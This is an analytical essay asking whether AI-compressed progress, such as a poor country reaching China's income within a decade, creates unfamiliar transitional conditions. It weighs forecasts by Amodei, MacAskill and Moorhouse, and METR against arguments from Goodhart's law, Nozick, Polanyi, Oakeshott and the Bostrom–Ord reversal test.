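# Speed of change as a source of unfamiliarity, even when the goals are endorsed

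## What is the worry about reaching familiar goals quickly?

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to compress decades of progress in medicine, energy and economic growth into a few years. Most of the results they name, such as fewer deaths from disease and less poverty, are things people have wanted for a long time, so people tend to argue about whether the results will arrive and who will get them, and less about the years in between. A society that changes very fast may pass through conditions for which it has no rules or considered opinions, even if its members would recognise and welcome the outcome.

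*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa, where Amodei put income at about $2,000 a head, would reach China's current income in five to ten years. Amodei presented this as a goal to work for, not as the default outcome. The essay's precedent is a group of East Asian economies that sustained growth of about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, roughly half the speed. A few small oil exporters have seen measured income rise faster, but oil money can do that while leaving most people's work and homes much as they were.

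China's current income level is familiar to the more than a billion people who live there, and few would object to a poor country reaching it. (The comparison covers China's income and what it buys, not its political system.) But almost nobody has lived in a country that went from being poor to having that income in a single decade.

### Where the worry comes from

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, often model an AI system as an optimizer, which searches among possible actions for the one that scores highest on some measure of success. A weak optimizer picks from ordinary options, but a strong one can find options that nobody had thought of. It can also change the world so much that people can't clearly judge the result by their values. Their convictions may conflict, leaving them unable to say whether the system has served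 them.

Part of the reasoning behind this fear is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, while discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts how Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The common version is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the slogan. The relevant one here is extremal Goodhart, in which somebody learns how a measure relates to a goal under ordinary conditions, then pushes the measure to an extreme where the relationship no longer holds. The relationship may have been only an approximation, like a straight line drawn through a short stretch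 of a curve, or the world may work differently past some threshold. In the paper's simplest model of a threshold, the goal equals the measure plus *x* up to a value *a*, and the measure plus *y* beyond it, so data from below *a* can't be used to determine *y*. For example, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule that is correct near the ground fails higher up.

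How worrying this is depends on the case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, particularly on how the very large gaps are distributed. With a long tail of large gaps, pushing the measure further can worsen results on the goal; in milder cases the extra effort is merely useless. Distance from ordinary conditions is therefore only a reason for suspicion. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes the extreme-value form as a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up, which makes it harder to foresee than a measure that is slightly off everywhere.

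Goodhart's law is about measures, and a person's moral sense is not obviously a measure of anything. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a blog post by Scott Alexander (2018), gives a reason to expect the same pattern in moral judgment, starting with the example of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first in surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries do better on positive emotion and African countries on meaning. A child learns the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, where all of these definitions give the same answer. Two people can therefore agree on nearly every comparison they make and not notice that they hold different concepts of happiness until somebody asks them about Finland and Costa Rica.

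Alexander argued that morality works the same way. Utilitarian, religious and rule-based ethics all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because people tested all of them against the same ordinary cases. Taken to extremes, they recommend universes that have nothing in common. Alexander compared this to the rail map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which line a passenger takes, but beyond West Oakland the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, someone who has always followed two moral systems at once will dislike the extreme version of either. Alexander limited the point to people who, like him, think morality depends on human conceptions of it. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can say that one extreme is correct. Even then, a society would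 have to find out which one, and it would rely on the same intuitions to do so.

One proposal in AI alignment is for AI systems to keep the outcomes they bring about within familiar conditions, meaning conditions close enough to what people have lived through that their existing judgments still apply. The proposal cannot forbid all novelty, because any useful invention changes something. One version would let AI pursue outcomes that resemble something people already know how to judge, and hold back on the rest. This rule would exclude Alexander's most alarming cases, which involve beings with the power to rearrange the universe, but it would allow AI to help a poor country reach China's income.

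### The argument

The argument against drawing the line by results needs four terms. An endorsed goal is an outcome that people already judge good on reflection, such as curing a disease or, in the running example, escaping poverty. The end state is the world once people have reached the goal, which in the example is the country with China's income. The transitional world is the world while the change is under way, when some parts have changed and others have not, such as the same country in its fourth or seventh year of growth. A settled judgment is a moral or practical view that most people hold and that has survived experience and argument, such as the view that parents should not have to choose which child to feed.

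1. People formed their settled judgments while the world around them was changing slowly.
2. Fast change produces combinations of old and new that slow change does not.
3. People have no settled judgment about some of those combinations.
4. So a limit on end states alone does not keep the world within familiar conditions.

Two quantities illustrate the worry, a country's income and how well its courts, schools, pensions and customs suit that income. A poor country with institutions suited to poverty is familiar, and so is a country with China's income and institutions suited to that income. If growth is slow, the institutions roughly keep pace, and the country passes through conditions that other countries have already experienced. If growth is fast, income may outpace the institutions, and the country spends some years with a middling income and the institutions of a poor one. If *F* is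 the set of familiar conditions and *w(t)* is the condition of the world at time *t*, with the change complete at time *T*, then a limit on end states guarantees that *w(T)* lies in *F* but does not restrict *w(t)* at any earlier time.

This geometric argument shows only that the transitional world could be unfamiliar. Whether it is depends on the argument's premises. None of them is obvious, and the sections below test each one.

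Premise 1 has some support from Amodei, who is otherwise an optimist about speed. He wrote that questions about how society is organised, such as how people will find meaning and earn a living once AI does most of the work, tend to be resolved only over time and in a decentralised way. His example is hunter-gatherers, who might have thought life without hunting and its rituals meaningless, and could not have pictured what people would do for a living in a mechanised society. If judgments about a way of life come from many people trying it and comparing notes, they take years to form, and a faster change will be over before they have formed. But people have also formed firm judgments during violent upheaval. Much of what people believe about rationing or refugees comes from wars and famines. Premise 1 probably holds for most settled judgments but not for some important ones.

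Slow change also produces odd mixtures, which complicates premise 2. Mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa by ordinary market sales, as Amodei points out, and reached many villages that had no piped water. The argument works only if fast change produces mixtures of a different kind, or so many at once that people cannot deal with them one by one.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Supporting it requires cases in which the old verdicts conflict or give no answer, because people judge merely new cases by analogy every day and usually manage. Suppose that custom in the example country obliges grown children to support their parents, and that it took shape when each generation earned about as much as the last. Ten years into the boom, a woman of twenty-five may earn six times what her parents earned at her age. Does she owe them a bare living, a fixed share of her pay, or a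 standard of living equal to her own? Nobody had to choose before, because the three came to much the same amount. This is a domestic example of what Alexander's rail map illustrates, and it doesn't require the power to rearrange the universe. The argument is open to challenge here, though, because families in the fast-growing East Asian economies faced a version of the same question over a longer period and found ways to live with it.

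### Known costs and unsettled questions

People who say that a change is "too fast" may mean that it will cause familiar harms, such as lost jobs or overcrowded cities. Economists call these harms adjustment costs when people suffer them while they and their institutions adapt, and when more time would reduce them. People may instead mean that the change will raise questions they do not know how to answer. In the example country, a farmer who loses a livelihood to imported machinery suffers a familiar harm, while the woman with the newly large salary faces an unsettled question.

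Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), contains both complaints but keeps them largely separate. In a chapter on work, he repeats a prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He expects the speed of this change to make the transition unusually painful, because people and labour markets are slow to react, but he does not claim that it will prevent employment from ever recovering. People can see what is wrong with that without new moral ideas. They disagree about how large the loss will be and who should pay for it, and the remedies Amodei lists, including better data on displacement and progressive taxation, are familiar.

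Another chapter of the essay, titled "Black seas of infinity", deals with "unknown unknowns" that might follow from a century of progress in a decade. The title is a phrase of H. P. Lovecraft's that Alexander had also quoted, for the region where concepts fail. Amodei lists much longer lives, modified human biology, human minds running as software, and an AI that watches a person constantly and dictates every action, so that the person has a good life but no freedom or pride of accomplishment. The list also includes a more familiar harm, mass addiction to AI companions, which people know how to judge however many it affects. The closely directed life is harder to judge, because people value both good results and running their own affairs and have rarely had to give up all of one for the other.

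Most of Amodei's hard cases, though, involve end states that would be new. No society has had minds running as software, for example. These cases are evidence that AI may raise unsettled questions, but very little evidence that speed does. The country that reaches China's income in ten years is a better test because its end state already exists, so anything unfamiliar must come from the path it takes.

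The two complaints also call for different responses. A government can weigh a known harm against the benefits of speed, which in a poor country include saving children who would otherwise die, and it can compensate the people who lose. It cannot weigh an unsettled question this way, because it does not know how much the answer matters, or even whether it counts against the change. People who had time to think might approve of everything that happened. Settling the question takes time, or some quicker way of reaching a judgment that will last. The two complaints also need different evidence. If the example country went through a decade of high unemployment, that would show that fast growth was harmful, but it would not support premise 3, because unemployment is a very familiar misfortune.

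## How fast is AI-driven progress expected to go?

Amodei's hope for poor countries is one of several predictions of compressed progress, in which decades' worth of advances happen in a few years. The most detailed prediction is about medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The 5 to 10 years start when someone builds what he calls "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. In October 2024, Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

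### Why a decade of medicine and not a year

Amodei asked how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, much as an economist asks how much an extra worker adds to a factory's output. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, a laboratory that is waiting for its mice to age gains little from cleverer scientists. He rejected both the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that missing data and social obstacles would cancel most of its advantage.

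Amodei listed five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves. Processes in the outside world take time, including experiments on cells, animals and people. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have more theories than their accelerators can test. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that greater intelligence would hardly help anyone predict them further ahead. People impose constraints through laws, habits and fears, which in Amodei's view have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. The laws of physics also set limits, such as the minimum energy a computation needs. AI could loosen most of these constraints over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, but it could not change the laws of physics.

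Amodei based the tenfold speed-up on how often major discoveries happen. He estimated that biology sees about one a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress. With many more talented researchers, human or artificial, they might come ten times as often. Part of his evidence is that the same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. He also argued that many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because Amodei blamed some of the delays on the scientific community's failure to support promising work, which might hold back cleverer researchers too.

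Amodei was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If a cure needs five year-long experiments in sequence, it takes five years whether ten laboratories are working or ten thousand. More laboratories can produce more cures in those five years, but they can't produce the first one any sooner. This is why Amodei could be open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years and still doubt 100 years in one. Clinical trials fit into his timetable because they are slow mostly when drugs barely work and need huge studies to show an effect. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

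Amodei expected nearly all natural infectious disease to be prevented or treated, and cancer deaths to fall by 95% or more. He supported the cancer forecast by noting that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate, a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. He also expected the human lifespan to double to about 150, though he cautioned that this may be impossible to confirm within the 5 to 10 years, since people would first have to live that long. A society that reached this goal could therefore have to set pension ages well before it knew that lifespans had doubled.

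### What 20% growth amounts to

Amodei was less confident about economies than about laboratories, because economies face more human constraints. He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

In the dream scenario, 20% growth takes sub-Saharan Africa to China's income in five to ten years, but at that rate it would take at least ten. An income of $2,000 growing by 20% a year would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level. Getting there in five years would take growth of about 44% a year. The 20% also refers to a country's total output, and sub-Saharan Africa's population has been growing by about 2.5% a year. If that continued, output per head would grow by about 17% a year, reaching roughly $9,700 after ten years and passing $12,400 during the twelfth year. At the 10% a year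 of the East Asian booms, the same rise would take nineteen years even with no population growth.

Amodei added that the same growth would lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current American income level, which he put at about $75,000 per person. Ten years of 20% annual growth multiplies income by about 6.2, so a country would have to start at about $12,100 per person to reach that level. China would exceed it, but India would fall far short.

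In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalled the earlier forecast as sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year, without limiting it to poor countries. After a decade of such growth, American output per head would be about $195,000 at the 10% rate and about $464,000 at the 20% rate. No large country has ever been that rich, so the level of wealth would be as unfamiliar to Americans as the speed of growth.

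In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that the pace he forecast, which he expected some readers to find tame, was "probably close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence." He did not say how he had estimated those limits, and no standard measure of them exists. In January 2026 he warned that a century of progress in a decade would bring its own problems, and that these "may come at us fast."

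Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expressed the same expectation in *Claude's Constitution*, a document that Anthropic uses to train its AI model, Claude. They wrote that many copies of Claude working autonomously could "potentially compress decades of scientific progress into just a few years." They had in mind defeating ancient diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty, which are widely endorsed goals. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, but now argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The risks he named were loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, rather than the worry about unsettled questions.

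### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reached a similar figure with a different method. They added up the mental work that people and AI put into research of every kind, rather than counting discoveries in one science, and asked what happens when AI's share overtakes the human share.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated the growth of AI research effort by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let companies run about 25 times as many AI "researchers" each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse considered this a low estimate because it leaves out any gain from the models becoming smarter.

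By one estimate, AI effort grows more than 500 times as fast as human effort, at 2,400% a year compared with 4%. The gap is smaller when measured by doubling time, but still roughly 80-fold, since human effort doubles about every eighteen years and AI effort about every two and a half months.

If AI effort simply adds to human effort, total effort after *t* years is

*R(t) = H × 1.04^t + A × 25^t*

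where *H* and *A* are the human and AI contributions at the start. Suppose AI begins by contributing 1% as much as people do. Total effort grows by 28% in the first year, and in the second it multiplies nearly sixfold. AI might therefore make little difference to the overall pace of research until shortly before it dominated, which means that slow progress now is poor evidence about the years that follow.

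MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it likely that AI would match the whole human research effort within two decades, and possible well within one. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year, because companies can no longer build larger training runs. Even at that rate, it is about ten million times larger after a decade. The aggressive scenario adds a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software of their successors. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Otherwise, each generation improves on the last by less, and the acceleration dies away. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought a loop that speeds up progress was about as likely as not.

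More effort doesn't produce progress in proportion. Economic models of this kind usually write the growth rate of technology as

*g = c × R^λ ÷ K^β*

where *R* is research effort, *K* is the existing stock of technology and *c* is a constant. With *λ* below 1, extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With *β* above 0, new discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that a century of progress in a decade would need research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or to double roughly every year. Their conservative scenario clears this so easily that it yields more than three centuries.

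The model so far treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories, equipment and slow experiments, the authors raised the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, still a thousandth of what the conservative scenario supplies. They argued that AI could choose experiments far more carefully and get more out of old data, and that simulations could replace some physical tests. But this allowance is the least certain number in the argument, because it assumes that more thinking can make up for missing experiments. That may not be true for the cure that needs five year-long experiments in a row.

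MacAskill and Moorhouse also pointed out that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine didn't advance. This makes their forecast more robust but less relevant to endorsed goals such as treating disease. Amodei's forecast, by contrast, is for a century of progress in biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion that a century of progress in a decade is likely also depends on AI developers not agreeing to slow down.

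### How long technology takes to spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the pace of AI-driven change will depend more on how quickly people put discoveries to use than on how quickly researchers make them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI's economic and social effects will take decades, because earlier technologies spread slowly and unpredictably and institutions shape how people use them. In his slides on the paper, which the World Bank hosts, Narayanan likewise wrote that AI will transform society "Over decades."

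For example, if a company released a model that read scans better than any doctor, a hospital would still have to buy it, connect it to old record systems, decide who is liable for its mistakes, retrain staff and persuade patients. A second model, twice as good, would shorten few of these steps. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which gives societies many chances to influence the result. They held that this would remain true even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the systems.

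If they are right, there is much less reason to worry about speed. A poor country that takes forty years to absorb a technology has time to adapt its courts and schools, however quickly research advances.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. The sum of human and AI research effort follows this pattern, barely changing for years before it jumps. But that sum describes only research, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the pattern and still expect the hospital to take twenty years.

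Amodei responded to the diffusion argument in January 2026. He agreed that some businesses would take years to adopt AI, and allowed for this in his forecast about entry-level jobs, but thought that slow diffusion would "merely buy us time." He wrote that companies were adopting AI faster than any previous technology, and that start-ups would either help the slow adopters or replace them. In a footnote, he accepted that many of the social consequences might come a few years after the technology. He and his opponents therefore both expect a lag, but disagree about whether it will last a few years or a few decades.

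Amodei seems to have conceded more than he intended with "merely," because time is scarce for anyone worried about speed. How much the lag helps depends on its form. If every hospital and firm starts five years late and then changes at full speed, the transition is just as abrupt, though people have five years' notice. If some start in the first year and others in the twentieth, the change spreads out, but for two decades people live in a society that has only partly changed. Amodei described one such outcome, in which Silicon Valley becomes an economy that runs at its own speed and leaves other places behind.

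### The pace in late 2026

AI itself is progressing faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks each model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes it on half of its attempts. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse used a doubling time of seven months and estimated that models would handle many month-long tasks in three to six years. METR's best-known plot showed the horizon doubling every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks,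 and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

A long time horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for that length of time. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. In the November tests, models did badly on some of the tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Working out what a newly rich daughter owes her parents is more like scoring a philosophical argument than fixing a program.

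METR also looked for signs of the feedback loop inside Anthropic, spending eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI's contribution explained about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

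The estimated twofold speedup is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmark scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

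People who accept the finding still disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend and found that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, might be less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also came to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but called an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. Davidson argued that doubling the pace without running short of computing power for experiments shows that such shortages don't slow progress immediately, but that they could still do so later.

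All of these figures describe AI companies improving AI. A tenfold speedup in biology would be a much larger and different kind of change. Much of AI research runs on computers, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow and trials to finish, so a doubling of pace at Anthropic is weak evidence about how soon medicine will speed up.

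## Can a transition be unfamiliar when its end state is not?

People can judge a change by *w(T)* alone, the state of the world when the change is complete, or they can also consider every earlier state *w(t)*. Someone who looks only at the end state can't object to a transition, however strange, if they like where it leads.

Suppose two versions of the poor country both start with an income of $2,000 per person. In the fast one, income grows by 20% a year for ten years and then levels off. In the slow one, it grows by 10% a year and takes nineteen years to reach roughly the same level. By year nineteen the two countries have the same income, laws, schools and customs, so anyone judging only the end state must judge them equally. But suppose officials in the fast country seized farms to build factories and repaid the owners years later, while officials in the slow one waited until the owners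 agreed to sell. Even if the families end up equally wealthy, most people would think worse of the fast country's history.

Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, distinguished end-result principles from historical ones. Under end-result principles, the justice of a distribution depends only on who has what. Under historical principles, it also depends on how they came to have it. Nozick noted that a thief's victims could have given him the same goods as presents, but that doesn't entitle him to keep them. He also counted as end-result any rule that only adds up a series of moments, for example by giving someone more now because they had less before. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, found that the distinction looks simple but turns into three or four categories that are hard to keep apart. For questions of speed, it matters whether someone judging the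 whole history adds up its moments or examines what people did to one another along the way.

Adding up the moments tends to favour speed. Over the nineteen years, a person on the average income would receive about $174,000 in the fast country and about $113,000 in the slow one, because the fast country spends nine of those years at the higher income level. Anyone who prefers the slow history on this method has to find something in the fast one bad enough to outweigh the extra $61,000 per person.

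Nozick's theory gives no reason to prefer slow change either. He held that "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just", and this rule applies however quickly the steps follow one another. Opponents of gradualism, the policy of spreading a change over more time to lower its adjustment costs, could use his best-known example. A million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, which leaves him with $250,000 and upsets whatever distribution people had favoured before. A government would have to keep interfering in free choices to maintain the old distribution, just as it would to hold growth to 10% if people kept choosing to build and invest faster. On this view, speed is a problem only when it leads to unjust steps, as when officials in a hurry stop waiting for owners to agree.

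### Why the rate might matter in itself

Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the speed of an improvement could determine whether it did more good than harm. He wrote that the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself", and that governments can often influence the rate when they cannot choose the direction.

Polanyi's example is the enclosure of farmland in Tudor England. Landlords fenced off open fields and commons, and many turned ploughed land over to sheep. Polanyi agreed that this was economic progress. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, and the wool supplied a cloth industry that eventually employed some of the people who had lost their farms. But a family that loses its house this year can't live on a weaving job that appears in twenty years. Polanyi argued that whether such families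 recovered depended on how fast the change happened compared with how fast they could adjust.

Suppose that 10,000 farmers in a district will lose their land, and that the towns can take on 500 new workers a year. If the change takes twenty years, each farmer who leaves finds a job. If it takes five, 2,000 farmers leave each year, and 7,500 are out of work by the end of the fifth. The towns need another fifteen years to absorb them. Every former farmer has a job by year twenty in either case, but the faster change leaves them without work for a combined 75,000 years. That total would shrink if faster growth also created jobs faster, so Polanyi's comparison of the rate of change with the rate of adjustment is more useful than a general rule against speed.

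Polanyi credited the Crown with keeping the pace of enclosure bearable. From the 1490s to the 1640s, it fought depopulation with laws and with relief for the victims. Earlier historians had thought the laws useless. H. de B. Gibbins called them "utterly vain", and James Gairdner took the constant repetition of the Acts as a sign that they did not work. Landlords had their own servants sworn onto juries, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field. Polanyi replied that a law can fail to stop a change and still slow it down. That is true, but to show that these laws did so, he needed an estimate of how fast enclosure would have gone without them, and his chapter contains none. He also accepted that the laws never seem to have obstructed the movement seriously, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed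 enclosure.

Enclosure also does not isolate the effect of speed. By Polanyi's account, lords tore down houses and took common land by violence and intimidation, which would have been wrong at any pace. And the struggle lasted a century and a half, far longer than the changes in the AI forecasts would take.

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott favoured slow change because nobody can foresee everything a change will bring, a reason that applies even when no one loses a livelihood. In his 1956 essay *On Being Conservative*, which Pollack (2009) quotes at length in *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont'd*, he wrote that "The total change is always more extensive than the change designed". The person who wants to innovate should therefore have to make the case. Oakeshott's conservative prefers limited innovations and "a slow rather than a rapid pace", with pauses to see what has happened and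 correct it. *A Conservative Disposition and Constitutional Change* (Gee and Webber, 2019) treats this outlook as advice about when, how and how much to change, which people of any party can use, and not as opposition to change.

Edmund Burke made a similar case in the eighteenth century. According to Philosophy Now's *Edmund Burke and the Politics of Reform*, he recommended slow reform because a change that looks good at first may turn out badly, and one that looks bad may turn out well. *Changes small and large* (2010) makes the related argument that people can predict the effects of small changes better, and can contain the damage more easily when they are wrong. But small steps help only if the results of one arrive before the next begins. If the example country needs eight years to see whether its reformed pensions pay enough, it can correct its mistakes during a nineteen-year transition.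 In a ten-year transition, most of the growth will be over by then. The argument is much weaker for something like a road toll, which a government can change every month and learn from straight away.

Oakeshott also thought that change threatens people's sense of who they are. *The Great Eternal Now* (2013) reproduces a passage in which he recalled that the Maasai, when they had to move to a new reserve in Kenya, gave its hills, plains and rivers the names of the ones they had left. On this view, people absorb something new by holding on to whatever is still familiar, which is harder if most of it changes at once. But Oakeshott also wrote, in lines that Gauthier excerpts in *Oakeshott on Being a Conservative*, that the wish to keep the present will be weak or absent where it is "arid" and offers little to enjoy. A family in the example country may want hunger and dirty water to end as soon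 as possible, and still want to keep its language and festivals. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) went further and defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. But that is a reason to protect particular things whatever the speed of change, since a slow change can destroy a village as completely as a fast one.

Expectations link speed more directly to what people owe one another. Brown's *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* discusses cases in which people believe that a government agency will do something and are justified in believing that it should. People make long-term plans based on such beliefs. If an occupation stops recruiting and then disappears over forty years, nearly everyone in it can finish their career, but if it disappears in one year, nearly everyone loses their career partway through. The start and end are the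 same, but only the fast change disappoints people who had arranged their lives around the old system. A duty to respect expectations therefore makes the speed of change matter in a way that Nozick's rule about just steps does not.

### The reversal test

All of these arguments might be rationalisations of a dislike of change. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and again fewer than 6% chose the more expensive, reliable one.

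Bostrom and Ord were defending technology that would make people more intelligent. Many people think this would have bad results overall, and most of them would also think it bad to make people less intelligent. They must therefore believe that the present level of intelligence is better than any level close to it. Since that would be quite a coincidence, Bostrom and Ord put the burden on them to explain it, and suspect bias if they can't. The same test works for other quantities that can go up or down, including the pace of progress. To pass it, a gradualist who thinks faster progress would be worse must either hold that slower progress would be better or explain why today's pace is the best one. Saying only that 3% growth feels normal is not a sufficient explanation.

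A better answer is that societies built their institutions for the pace of change they had. Schools train people for careers that last decades, and pension funds plan for lifespans that rise slowly, so both may work better near the usual pace than far above or below it. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument, that evolution may have given the human heart the right size for the body. They accept it only for traits whose role and trade-offs have not changed since the Stone Age. The gradualist argument has a similar limit, because the best pace may rise if a country redesigns its schools and pensions.

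Bostrom and Ord also accept transition costs as a reason to leave things alone. Few people doubt that the metric system is superior, but the United States might still be right not to adopt it, because switching would cost so much. For intelligence, they reply that the disruption would be temporary, while the benefits would be permanent. That is a reason to change rather than not change, but not a reason to reach the same end state in ten years rather than nineteen, because the permanent benefits arrive either way. Arriving sooner adds only nine years of them, so a gradualist has to weigh that temporary gain against the temporary harm of a hurried transition. If the gain is that fewer children die, the harm must be very large to justify waiting.

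Their second test, the double reversal test, accounts for the drawbacks of the transition itself. In the thought experiment, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so people receive a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison starts to clear, and people will become cleverer than they have ever been unless someone intervenes. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it would be absurd to add more poison, then it would have been good to raise intelligence even without the poison.

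A version of the test for pace might begin with a long drought that cuts a country's growth from 4% a year to 2%. The government brings it back to 4% with new farming methods. Then the rains return, and growth rises to 6%. Few people would want the government to ban the new methods to get back to 4%, so anyone who objects to 6% growth in other circumstances may well be biased. The test is less informative about 20% growth. Bostrom and Ord note that their first test is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. Someone who prefers gradual change can consistently welcome 6% growth and reject 20%.

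Bostrom and Ord mainly set aside the idea that a state's value depends on how people brought it about, a view close to Nozick's. They also thought their tests might change fewer minds about economic policy than about human enhancement, perhaps because people have more experience of economic change and are less biased about it. Clarke (2016) argued that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they believed, and that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way they missed. A preference for slow change survives the reversal test if it is based on how long people and institutions need to adjust, but not if it is based on the present pace being normal.

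### Three objections

Slow change also passes through unfamiliar conditions. The first countries to industrialise took generations to do it and still had no model to follow. Gradualists can still claim that a slow path leaves fewer questions open at once. Suppose a transition raises thirty questions nobody knows how to answer, such as what a newly rich daughter owes her parents, and people need five years of experience to settle each one. If the transition takes thirty years, one new question arises each year, and about five are open at any time. If it takes ten, three arise each year, and about fifteen are open. Questions can also depend on one another, since what the daughter owes depends partly on the pension the state will pay. Five open questions make 10 pairs that might interact, and fifteen make 105.

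These numbers are invented too, and people might need less than five years if a fast change gave them more cases to learn from. The reply works as long as speed shortens the transition by more than it shortens the time needed to settle a question. But it makes the difference between fast and slow change one of degree, which is an important concession to the critic, and it does not show that speed produces a special kind of strangeness.

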